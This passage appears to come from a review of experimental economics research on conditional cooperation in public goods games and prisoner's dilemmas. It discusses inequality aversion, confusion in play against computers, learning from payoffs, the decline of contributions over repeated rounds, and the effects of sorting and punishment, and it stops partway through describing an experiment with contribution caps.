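Robert Sugden's *Reciprocity* (1984) proposes a moral duty. If everyone else in a group contributes at least a certain amount, and you would want everyone to contribute that much, you owe at least that amount too. The duty does not require anyone to contribute first. Applied to the whole group, it requires you to match the least generous of the others, not the average.

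Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed instead that people dislike unequal payoffs. In their theory, a person who earns more than somebody else loses β units of satisfaction for each unit of the difference, where β varies from person to person and is below 1. A person who earns less loses at least as much per unit. In a larger group, the person averages these losses over the other members.

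In the Zurich game, contributing a token costs a member 0.6 and gives each other member 0.4, so it narrows the payoff gap with each of them by 1. Someone who is ahead of all three others will therefore keep giving if β is above 0.6, but only until they match the lowest of the other contributions. Another token would put them behind that member, which hurts them by at least β/3. Narrowing the gaps with the other two is worth at most 2β/3, so the net benefit is at most β/3, which is less than the 0.6 the token costs.

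Sugden's duty and Fehr and Schmidt's theory thus both predict that a person will match the lowest contributor in this game. If the others give 4, 6 and 8, the predicted contribution is 4, although their average is 6. Participants in the strategy method respond only to averages, so those who expect uneven contributions might sensibly enter slightly lower numbers, which could explain part of what looks like a self-serving bias.

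The behavior of the American online workers is harder to explain with the theory of inequality. By the same calculation, matching requires a β of only 1/3 in their dilemma, compared with 0.6 in their public goods game, so everyone who matched in the public goods game should also have matched in the dilemma. But 79 percent matched in the public goods game and 58 percent in the dilemma. Confusion could explain this, and so could a preference for partial matching, which the simplest form of the theory does not allow when all the others give the same amount.

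Matthew Rabin set out a third theory in 1993, based on intentions, in which people want to help those who are being kind to them and hurt those who are being unkind. This theory and inequality aversion would predict different behavior if a lottery set the other members' contributions. A person who dislikes unequal payoffs would still match those contributions, but a person who rewards kindness would have no reason to.

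### When matching becomes more expensive

Making people give up more to match others' contributions can show whether they match out of duty or for another reason. Sugden's duty applies whenever a person prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting, however tempting it is to defect. A person who dislikes inequality weighs it against what they would give up to remove it, and a person who rewards kindness also decides how much to give up to do so.

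Baader and colleagues had 106 American online workers and 143 British students play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In every game, each player earned 500 points if both cooperated. Nobody learned any results until the end, so changes in behaviour could not come from experience with other players. If the first player cooperates, an inequality-averse second player should cooperate too when β exceeds

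second player's gain from defecting / (that gain + first player's loss).

These are the results for the four games in which mutual defection paid 400 points each:

| Second player's gain from defecting | First player's loss | β needed to match | Online workers who matched | Students who matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 320 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 300 | 460 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
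| 300 | 320 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

People were less likely to match when defecting earned them more, and more likely to match when defecting would hurt the first player more, though not every difference was statistically significant. If they had followed a strict duty to match, the share who matched would have been the same in every row. Only 13 percent of the online workers and 10 percent of the students matched in all eight games. Most people switched strategies at least once, so somebody who counts as a conditional cooperator in one experiment could count as a free rider in another.

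Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since they have less reason to avoid a mistake that costs little. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 97 second players each decided how to respond to cooperation in 64 games. In 16 of these, cooperating paid more than defecting, so a selfish player would not want to defect every time. The 64 choices were enough to estimate each person's error rate separately from the weight they placed on the other player's earnings. Two thirds of the second players placed a clearly positive weight on those earnings. Another 12 percent consistently chose whatever paid them most, and 6 percent cooperated in every game. In the published version, Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but the result of social preferences combined with particular incentives.

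This is good evidence that most people care about others' payoffs, and that few feel bound to match whatever the cost. It is less useful for distinguishing inequality aversion from kindness, since people motivated by either could weigh matching against its cost. It also doesn't rule out that some people feel a duty to match. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, classified a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators and observed them in games with different incentives. These people matched one for one only where doing so could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. That resembles Sugden's condition that people owe a contribution only if they would want everyone to make it.

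Thöni and Volk, by contrast, found similar shares of conditional cooperators across experiments with different marginal returns and group sizes. The two findings are compatible if people respond to a higher cost by matching less steeply. Someone in a public goods game who used to give 8 tokens when others gave 10 and now gives 4 is still a conditional cooperator. The same drop in willingness to cooperate can turn a cooperator into a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, because players can only cooperate or defect.

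### A field experiment on donations

In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) tested matching outside the laboratory. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked its students whether they wanted to add 7 francs to their fees for a loan fund, 5 francs for a fund supporting foreign students, both or neither. Frey and Meier had the university tell 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64 percent of students had contributed in the past, and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true; one came from a recent semester and the other was a ten-year average.

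Of the students who saw the higher figure, 77.0 percent gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7 percent of those who saw the lower one. The gap of 2.3 percentage points could have been due to chance. But more than half of the students had given in every previous semester and about a tenth had never given, which left little room to influence them. After adjusting for past behaviour, Frey and Meier estimated a statistically significant effect of 4.6 points. Students who had given in only some semesters reacted most.

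An 18-point difference in what students heard about others thus changed their own giving by about a quarter as much. In the laboratory, the American online workers raised their contributions by about two thirds of a token for each token in the others' average. The university experiment was a milder test, because students could only give or refuse and already had some idea of what others did. Students who saw the higher figure gave more often than those who received no information, but students who saw the lower figure gave about as often as those who received none.

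Frey and Meier also show that inferring matching from people's expectations can be misleading. They paid a separate group of students for accurate guesses about how many others gave. Students who expected 64 percent to give were about 11.5 points more likely to give than those who expected 46 percent, more than twice the effect of telling students those figures. Much of that difference probably arose because generous people assume others are generous too. Adjusting for past giving reduced the difference to 5.3 points.

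The experiment does not show why the students responded. They may have been following a norm or returning other people's generosity, and laboratory attempts to separate those motives had produced conflicting results. They may also have taken other students' donations as a sign that the funds were worth supporting. Laboratory subjects do not need such a sign, because the instructions state exactly what a contribution is worth.

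## The view that matching comes from confusion or learning

Participants may misunderstand even clear instructions. Someone who wrongly thinks that contributing is profitable whenever the others contribute will match them to earn more. In the strategy method, this person's answers look just like those of someone who cares about fairness. Sceptics argue that many of the people experimenters class as conditional cooperators are making this mistake.

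### Groups with one human member

In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) tested for confusion by putting some participants in groups with three computers and telling them so. Contributing in such a group costs the participant money and helps nobody. Participants still gave 28.6 percent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 percent in groups of people. If people give to computers only because they are confused, confusion accounts for 54 percent of contributions in groups of people.

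In a repeated game, people react to what they have seen, so a fair comparison also needs matching histories. *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a method that gives each participant in an all-human group a "twin" who plays with computers and sees the same contributions from the others in every round. The twin also has a sealed envelope containing the computers' choices, and can open it afterwards to check that their own play did not influence those choices. With this method, Ferraro and Vossler attributed 52 percent of contributions to confusion. *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Ferraro and Vossler, 2010) reports that confusion did not fade with repetition and that confused players took cues from the other players' behaviour.

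Cotten and colleagues call these players "herders," because they treat other people's contributions as a hint about which choice pays best. Herding would produce matching without concern for others. Ferraro and Vossler used the strategy method with 40 people whose partners were computers, and about half fitted the definition of conditional cooperators.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same with 72 people. The game had the same group size, endowment and marginal return as the original Zurich experiment, but the other three members were computers that contributed at random. Half the participants were conditional cooperators, the same share as among the Zurich students, who played with one another. Another 21 percent were free riders, and 29 percent fitted neither type. When the participants then played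 with real people, their behaviour correlated with how they had played with the computers. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

Neither study gave the same people the strategy method with both kinds of partner. The Lausanne experiment in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* did, with 845 participants:

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
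| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

A person who matches only out of fairness should match people and give computers nothing. In the study, 7 percent of participants did this, while 65 percent matched both. The test is strict, because giving the computers a single token in any of the 21 entries meant failing it. About three quarters of those who gave to people changed at least one entry for the computers, but the averages differ by less than a token, so most people's changes were probably small.

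The same paper argues that the contribution table encourages matching, because seeing a column of 21 boxes, each next to a different number, can lead people to think their answers should vary. To see how much the layout mattered, the experimenters filled in the boxes for some participants, who were free to change them. When every box started at 0, 58 percent of the 64 participants still replaced the zeros with a matching pattern for computers, which lost them money and took effort. When every box started at 20, 81 percent matched the computers and only one person in 64 gave them nothing. The starting numbers influenced people, but matching was common with both.

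### What play against computers can show

These experiments show that people can produce the whole pattern of conditional cooperation even when nobody else can benefit. A contribution table that rises with what others give is therefore weak evidence of a concern for fairness. It is harder to say how much of the giving in ordinary groups comes from confusion, because subtracting average giving with computers from average giving with people assumes that people have no social reason to give to a computer.

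When people match what others do in everyday life, those others are usually human, and a participant may carry the habit into a game with machines. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* accepts this possibility but argues that the same habit could be misapplied in a single game with strangers, so experimenters still couldn't infer people's preferences from their choices. This is a good reply to anyone who treats each contribution as a considered judgement about fairness. But it doesn't show that participants misunderstand the payoffs, and a habit of matching could still sustain cooperation outside the laboratory.

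*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that players in a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a person, but defected more against a roulette wheel. Those players knew nothing about how the computer made its choices. In the public goods experiments, participants knew that the computers' contributions were random or fixed in advance, so these computers were more like the roulette wheel. The objection is therefore weaker here, but a test without artificial players would be better.

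### Asking people whether they understand

Burton-Chellew and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking players whether the contribution that earns them the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. Conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to get this wrong. Everyone had already worked through the standard practice questions, but only one of the four brings out the conflict between personal and group earnings. The standard instructions also describe contributing as "investing" in a project, which may suggest a risky venture that pays off if enough people join.

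Better training might solve the problem. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer ten practice questions correctly, with feedback, before continuing. They then asked participants how much they should contribute in a single game to earn the most for themselves if the others had given 30 tokens. Only 2.5 percent got this wrong in one experiment and 4 percent in the other. Participants gave significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people, and that social norms may explain most of what they give when playing with computers.

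Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment answered the 2016 question incorrectly, even after all that training. Someone who understands the game should get both questions right. The newer question fixes the others' total at 30, so a participant can answer it without realizing that zero is also best at every other total. It can also fail to detect people who think that their own contribution will influence the others within the same round. Other researchers have found higher error rates. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40 percent failed a similar question after passing a quiz.

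Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training reduced confusion. Participants also kept giving substantial amounts to computers. In their reply to Strømland's group, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it doesn't establish how much confusion there was in earlier ones.

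More explanation does not always help people understand the game. In an online public goods game described in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43 percent of participants given short instructions could say what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. With long instructions and numerical examples, only 32 percent could. With a third version, which added a tool to the instructions, 51 percent could.

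Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's, and did not tell the others. The information had no statistically significant effect on contribution tables, ordinary contributions or what people expected from others. If half of all giving came from not knowing that contributing nothing earns an individual the most, the information should have reduced giving noticeably. This is the most direct evidence against the sceptics' estimate, but participants may have read the information without absorbing it, and a non-significant result does not rule out a modest effect.

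### Matching a meaningless number

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, separated the possible causes without using computer players. Their 191 students in Prague played in groups of four people, each with 10 tokens and a marginal return of 0.75. Everyone could try out different contributions on a payoff simulator first. They then filled in four contribution tables in varying order, with no feedback in between. The payoffs were the same each time, but the number they responded to had a different meaning:

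- In the standard version, it was the average of what the other three members had chosen to give.
- In the second, the other members' contributions were copies of what three people outside the group had given. The members had not chosen these amounts, so there was no kindness to return.
- In the third, a computer set the other members' contributions at random, so they also carried no information about how people behave.
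- In the fourth, the number was the average of three random draws unrelated to anyone's contribution. It could not help a participant who wanted to equalize payoffs.

In the fourth version, the other members' contributions still affected everyone's earnings, so a generous person had a reason to give, but no reason to give more when the number was higher.

| What the number represented | Extra giving per extra token shown | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
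|---|---|---|---|
| The other members' choices | 0.50 | 57.6% | 12.0% |
| Contributions copied from outsiders | 0.49 | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Contributions set at random | 0.44 | 52.9% | 15.2% |
| An unrelated random number | 0.32 | 40.8% | 19.4% |

About two thirds of the response therefore remained when the number meant nothing. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this part mainly to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to give an answer closer to an irrelevant number one has just seen. They attribute about a quarter of the response to inequality aversion, a tenth to conformity and almost nothing to returning kindness, based on the differences between the other rows.

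Participants may have overlooked the change because they had seen so many similar tables. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore gave 60 new people only the standard version and another 60 only the meaningless number, with clear instructions that it was unrelated to contributions. The response to the meaningless number was now 59 percent as large as the response to real contributions, and 45 percent as large among those who answered every quiz question correctly. These people responded somewhat more to real contributions and somewhat less to the meaningless number than the full sample did, though the differences were not statistically significant. Confusion may therefore hide some genuine matching as well as produce behavior that looks like matching.

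Some participants may have matched the meaningless number because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Katuščák and Miklánek calculate from other researchers' measurements of such effects that this could explain at most 22 percent of the response to it.

The breakdown assumes that the causes add up, which may not be true if a confused person also cares about fairness. The estimate for kindness may also be negligible because giving together took little sacrifice in this game, and people might return kindness more readily when it costs the giver something. When the other three each gave one more token, each of them paid 1 and got back 2.25. In the Zurich game, each would have got back 1.2.

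### When matching would hurt everyone

People who copy others because they are confused should match even when matching is plainly a bad idea. Fallucchi and colleagues used this to test whether the people who match most closely understand what they are doing. They had 148 people at the University of East Anglia play four games using the strategy method, without feedback. The first was the usual game. In the other three, each additional token a participant kept was worth less than the one before, so even a selfish person should contribute some tokens.

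In the simplest of these games, each token given to the project paid every member 40 pence. The thirteenth token that a participant kept was worth 43 pence and the fourteenth only 37, so a participant earned the most by keeping 13 and giving 7, whatever the others did. If the others gave an average of 2, a participant who matched them would earn 75 pence less than by giving 7, and each of the others would earn £2 less.

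People who matched one for one in the usual game rarely made this mistake. The typical strong matcher gave 7 tokens when the others averaged 7 or less and matched them one for one above that. In the two remaining games, the best selfish contribution rose or fell with what the others gave, and the typical strong matcher also gave that amount when the others gave little. Only four of the 148 participants consistently chose contributions that hurt everyone in all three games, and two of them were strong matchers.

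Fallucchi and colleagues think that these people were following a social norm against giving less than others. Inequality aversion explains the behaviour less well, because a person would have to dislike inequality far more than people appear to in other experiments to match one for one in these games. Someone who disliked it that much would also match low contributions, even though this leaves everybody worse off.

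This is good evidence of real conditional cooperation, but only among the 27 percent of participants who were strong matchers. Another 22 percent were weak matchers, who gave about half as much as the others did in the usual game. In two of the three new games, their contributions were hard to tell apart from those of selfish participants. Some of them may have been selfish people who misunderstood the usual game. If so, there would be far fewer genuine conditional cooperators than under the standard classification.

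Fallucchi and colleagues labelled every token with what it would earn in each account, and this clearer presentation may have reduced confusion. Of the participants who were free riders in their contribution tables, only 6 percent gave anything in the unconditional decision, compared with 22 percent in three earlier experiments by Fischbacher and various colleagues. However, the shares of the main types hardly changed, so the labels did not eliminate conditional cooperation.

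### Learning from one's own payoffs

In a repeated game, people can also come to look like conditional cooperators by learning from what they earn. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić et al., 2010), volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a grid, making one choice per round that applied to all eight neighbours. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, but players who had just defected showed no such increase. Researchers call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation because a person's response to others depends on their own last choice.

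A simple form of reinforcement learning can produce it. Suppose that each player has an aspiration level, meaning a payoff that he or she considers satisfactory. After earning more than this, the player becomes more likely to repeat the last move, and after earning less, more likely to switch. The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed a rule of this kind in the 1950s. Let p be the player's current chance of contributing, and let s measure how far the payoff was above or below the aspiration level, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new chance of contributing is then:

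- after contributing, p + (1 − p)s if the payoff was satisfactory and p + ps if it was not
- after defecting, p − ps if the payoff was satisfactory and p − (1 − p)s if it was not

The next table applies the rule to the five-player game with c = 10 and r = 3. The aspiration level is 4, and s = (payoff − 4)/40. Players who have just contributed usually had a higher chance of contributing beforehand, so the contributor starts with a contribution probability of 0.6 and the defector with 0.2.

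| Other members who contributed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chance of contributing, after contributing | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| New chance of contributing, after defecting | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Both players earn more when others contribute. For the contributor, the higher payoff reinforces contributing, so the top row rises, as a conditional cooperator's answers would. For the defector, it reinforces defecting, so the bottom row falls. The rule uses only the player's own move and payoff, so neither player needs to care about the others or know what they did.

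People who want to match others should still respond to others' contributions after they themselves have defected, so the moody pattern is easier to explain by learning than by a fixed preference for matching. But part of the pattern could come from a mixture of different types of people. Free riders defect in most rounds whatever their neighbours do, so they make up many of the players who have just defected and flatten that group's average response. Grujić and colleagues found such a mixture. A model with cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators reproduced the distribution of earnings in their experiment, while a model in which everyone behaved alike did not.

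Learning within a game also cannot explain contribution tables, because participants fill them in without seeing any results. It also doesn't easily explain why the partner's identity matters. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* compares two-player games of direct reciprocity, where people can return help to the partner who helped them, with games of generalized reciprocity, where they can only help somebody else. The last round's outcome had a greater effect on people's next move in the direct games. A player who responded only to payoffs would have no reason to respond differently in the two kinds of game.

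Experiments on repeated public goods games have also produced conflicting evidence about learning. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) found that contributions fell faster when people saw their own earnings than when they saw only what others gave. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), however, concluded that simple learning cannot produce the changes usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

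### Whether moody players could last

The three types in Grujić and colleagues' experiment earned about the same, so none had an obvious advantage. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) models such a mixture. It calculates each type's average payoff over a very long game and looks for population shares at which all three types earn the same. In the model, the mixture could last in groups of two to four. For groups of five, the search found no such shares, though they might still exist. The paper does prove that none can exist as groups become infinitely large.

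The volunteers had eight neighbours each, which made their groups larger than any in which the model found coexistence. Their similar earnings over a limited number of rounds therefore do not mean that the mixture would survive if people copied whoever earned most. But if moody behaviour comes from a general habit of repeating whatever has worked well, people may have acquired that habit in other situations. It could last because it works well there, even if it earns less than defection in a large group.

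## Why contributions fall over repeated rounds, and what stops the fall

In experiments with a known last round, cooperation usually declines, although people who match one another's contributions could in principle sustain it for as long as the game lasts. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 students in Zurich played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4. Average contributions fell from about 8 of each student's 20 tokens at the start to about 2 at the end.

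Those students met a new random group in every round. People who stay in the same group usually contribute more, according to Gächter's survey *Conditional cooperation* (2006), and their contributions can hold steady before falling. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, studied fixed groups of three, whose members gave 9.5 of 20 tokens on average. Their contributions stayed fairly steady for eight rounds and then dropped, which is easy to explain because players near the end have little future cooperation left to protect. The steady fall among strangers is harder to explain this way, since they had almost no shared future to protect from the start.

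Economists have proposed four main explanations:

- Most people match imperfectly. If everyone gives a little less than they expect from the others, contributions shrink from round to round.
- Free riders lower the group's average, and matchers follow it down.
- People become less willing to match as they play.
- People learn from their earnings that contributing loses them money.

If imperfect matching or free riding is the cause, people's willingness to match can stay the same throughout. Only their expectations have to change.

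### How fast matchers give up

Suppose a group has one free rider and three matchers, who each give 80 percent of what they expect the others to give on average. Each matcher gives 10 tokens in round one and sees the others give 10, 10 and zero, an average of 6.7. Expecting the same average in round two, each gives 80 percent of it, or 5.3 tokens. By the same rule, each gives 2.8 in round three. Matchers' contributions almost halve each round because the free rider lowers the average they see by a third and they give only 80 percent of that average.

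Real contributions fall more slowly, and Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment shows why. They asked the students in every round what they expected the others to give, and paid them extra for accurate guesses. The students moved their expectations only part of the way towards what they had just seen:

new belief = 0.415 × others' last average + 0.569 × old belief + 0.118

In the example, a matcher who gives 10 tokens in round one must have expected an average of 12.5. After seeing an average of 6.7, the matcher now expects 10.0 and gives 8.0. A matcher who expected the average to stay at 6.7 would give 5.3.

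The next table shows what each matcher gives with and without the free rider. Without one, the group has four matchers.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider, matchers expect a repeat of the last round | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| One free rider, slow-moving beliefs | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| No free rider, matchers expect a repeat of the last round | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
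| No free rider, slow-moving beliefs | 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

With slow-moving beliefs and a free rider, the group's average falls from 7.5 to 1.2, close to the fall from 8 to 2 in the experiment. But the second and third rows are almost the same, even though only one includes a free rider. An experimenter who saw only contributions could not tell these two groups apart, so it helps to measure beliefs and willingness to match separately.

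### Separating willingness from beliefs

Fischbacher and Gächter measured both. Each student played the ten rounds and filled in a contribution table like those in the original Zurich experiment. Three sessions began with the tables and the other three with the ten rounds, but the order made no detectable difference to the tables. Of the students, 55 percent were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free riders, 12 percent had hump-shaped tables and 10 percent fitted none of these types.

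A student's table and stated belief together give a predicted contribution for each round. Students whose tables rose more steeply also responded more to their beliefs in the ten rounds, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). On average, students gave more than their tables predicted but less than they expected others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students were trying to keep cooperation going in the session as a whole, even though they kept changing groups.

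To find out what drove the decline, they simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions, starting from the students' actual first-round contributions and beliefs.

| How simulated players contribute | If they expect a repeat of the last round | If their beliefs move slowly, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| They match their beliefs exactly | Contributions stay at about 8 | Contributions stay close to 8 |
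| They follow the students' own tables | Contributions fall much faster than in the experiment | Contributions closely follow the experiment |
| They all follow one average table | Contributions fall fast, then level off | Contributions follow the experiment until they level off near the end |

Students lowered their beliefs about what others would contribute only because contributions fell. If everyone had contributed exactly what they expected others to, the way students updated their beliefs would have reduced contributions by at most 14 percent over the whole game. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions fall because people match others' contributions imperfectly, and that free riders only speed up the decline.

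The close fit is weaker evidence than the comparison between rows, because the simulation used weights that Fischbacher and Gächter had estimated from the same ten rounds. But the last row does not show what would happen without free riders, because the average table includes their zero contributions. That table starts at 0.96 tokens and rises by 0.425 for each token the others give, so players who followed it would settle at about 1.7 tokens. Leaving out the 32 free riders raises these figures to 1.24 and 0.55, and contributions would then settle at about 2.8 tokens. The conclusion therefore still holds that people with these tables would end up giving very little, even without free riders.

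### When people stop matching

This explanation assumes that people's tables stay the same while they play. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this by asking for a new table in every round. Their 134 participants in Trento played ten rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each time. Each player had 100 tokens and could send 0, 50 or 100 to the partner, who received three times that amount. Before learning who would move first, everyone stated what they would send as first mover and how they would reply to each possible transfer. They also stated what they expected their partner to do.

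About two thirds of participants began as conditional cooperators of some kind. Andreozzi and colleagues called a person stable if their strategy type in round one was also their most common one in the last five rounds. Of those who began by always keeping everything, 77.1 percent were stable, compared with 29.6 percent of those who began by matching exactly. People moved mostly from exact matching to keeping everything, and almost never in the other direction.

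Changing beliefs explain only part of this shift. The odds that a person chose a matching strategy fell by about 21 percent per round, and still fell by about 16 percent per round after Andreozzi and colleagues controlled for what people expected of their partners.

Andreozzi and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the decline in matching. Matchers may be reacting to the discovery that some people would never return a favour. Selfish people may be learning that matching a stranger's transfer costs them money. Or people may cooperate early because they could meet the same partners again, and stop as the end approaches. The experimenters tested the first possibility by showing first movers in half the sessions their partner's full set of replies, which made selfish partners much easier to spot. This had no noticeable effect on how fast matching declined, so they think learning about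 the game probably matters more than disappointment in other people.

It is not clear why the tables changed in Trento but not in Zurich, where students who had already played ten rounds gave much the same answers as beginners. Perhaps people reconsider a strategy only when they have to state it repeatedly and see what it earns. Matching may also have weakened in Zurich during actual play, even though the tables stayed much the same. Among students who fitted one of the named types, contributions were closer to an exact match of their beliefs in the first five rounds and closer to the less generous tables in the last five.

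### Learning that defection pays

The best evidence for learning is Burton-Chellew and Guérin's finding that contributions fall faster when people see their own earnings than when they see only what others gave. Among 616 people in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, the difference was 1.7 percentage points per round. Players who saw only their earnings could work out the others' average contribution and match it, so seeing earnings must have had a separate effect.

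Two other sources support the idea that people learn from payoffs. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that participants learned to give less even when the other players were computers choosing at random. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites Burton-Chellew and West, who found in a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games that people learned to defect sooner when it was easier to see that defecting paid best.

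But learning about the game cannot fully explain the fall, since people can treat two groups differently at the same time. Gächter's survey describes an experiment in which Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter put each of 126 people in two groups of three for 20 rounds. The two games were identical, but most people gave more to whichever group had given more in the previous round. Someone who had only learned that contributing loses money would have cut back in both. Simple reinforcement learning could still produce the pattern, because people also earned more in the more generous group.

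### Fresh starts

Restarting the game also tests the learning explanation. James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when an experimenter restarted a finished public goods game. People who had permanently learned that defection pays should have kept defecting after the restart.

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory. They followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone, most with about five members, for up to five years. Members made monthly payments on a joint loan, and if the group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to further credit. Each member was tempted to pay less than a fair share and let the others make up the difference.

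Groups that repaid well enough could take out another loan, usually with the same members. Among groups that did, the share of each scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by about 0.6 percentage points a month during a loan, then rose by an average of 4.2 points at the start of the next one. The decline was faster in later loans.

Sabin and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to fading motivation. Borrowers they interviewed described members as "relaxed" or "tired of paying." New loans also bring new cash, which could explain some of the recovery. To check this, they measured how promptly each group made any payment, however small, and found a similar pattern. But the lender's staff also reminded members of their shared responsibility before each loan, so it is hard to tell whether the reminder or the new start mattered more.

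This evidence doesn't rule out learning in ordinary public goods games. Borrowers lose future credit if their group fails, so defecting is not always profitable and they have less reason to learn to defect. Their behavior does show that cooperation can fade for years even when people know the rules and one another. Fading motivation is also compatible with people matching how much others cooperate. When some members slacken, the others notice and may become less willing to cover for them.

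### Putting generous people together

If matchers stop cooperating because others in their group give too little, they should keep cooperating when grouped with people who give more. Gächter and Thöni tested this by having students play a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.6. They then ranked the students by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. The students learned about the ranking only after the first round, so they could not have given more just to get into a better group. Each new group then played ten rounds, with its members knowing what their partners had given in the first round.

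| | Sorted groups | Randomly formed groups |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| Most generous third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |

These are average contributions over the ten rounds. Gächter and Thöni divided the random groups into thirds afterwards, by how much each group had contributed. The most generous sorted groups therefore contributed more than even the random groups that contributed most by chance. In the last round, when contributions could no longer influence later rounds, at least half of the members of these sorted groups still gave all 20 tokens.

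The effect of sorting is good evidence against the idea that people simply learn to defect. The same kind of students played the same game for the same number of rounds in both conditions, yet sorting raised average contributions by almost half. It also suggests that some people match almost fully as long as their partners do too, which limits the imperfect-matching explanation. If the most generous people had matched only 80 percent of what they expected from others, their contributions would have fallen even when they were grouped together.

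Students in the least generous groups had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the single round. Judging from the overall average, they gave about 8 when they played repeatedly with one another, until cooperation collapsed in the final round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these students realized they had no cooperators to exploit and could earn money only by cooperating with one another for a while. Some may also have been matchers who had expected little from others.

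None of these groups could single out a defector. Responding to the group as a whole was enough in the best groups because they had hardly anyone to deter. Telling people about the sorting may have helped by raising their expectations, but it does not seem essential. Gächter's survey cites work in which Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues regrouped people by their contributions without telling them, and this also changed how much they gave compared with random grouping.

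In randomly formed groups, punishment can provide much of the benefit of sorting. Gächter and Thöni let members of some groups see each other's contributions and then pay 1 token to take 3 from anyone they chose. Average contributions in random groups rose from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens. The most generous sorted groups did about as well without punishment as the best random groups did with it. Punishment is aimed at individuals, so a contributor can respond to a free rider without withdrawing from everyone else. It does not always bring contributions to a high level, since the least generous sorted groups punished the most and still gave only 8.8 tokens on average. The title of the paper on expressed disapproval indicates that words alone are weaker than punishment.

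### Agreeing on how to respond

Matchers can also fail to sustain contributions because they respond to the same free rider in different ways. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, give an example with three players, where two contribute 10 and the third contributes nothing. In the next round, a reciprocator could give 10 again to support the other contributor, give nothing to punish the free rider, or give 5, the average of what the other two gave. If one gives 5 and the other gives nothing, the one who gave 5 has been hurt by a fellow reciprocator and may stop contributing too.

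Ozono and colleagues tried to solve this by making the response automatic. Their 168 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 100 points per round and a marginal return of 0.4. In some groups, a cap limited how much each member could contribute, starting at 10 points. If all four members gave the full amount allowed, the cap rose by 10 for the next round. Otherwise it fell to the lowest contribution. Other groups saw the same number as a target but could exceed it, and a control group played the ordinary game.

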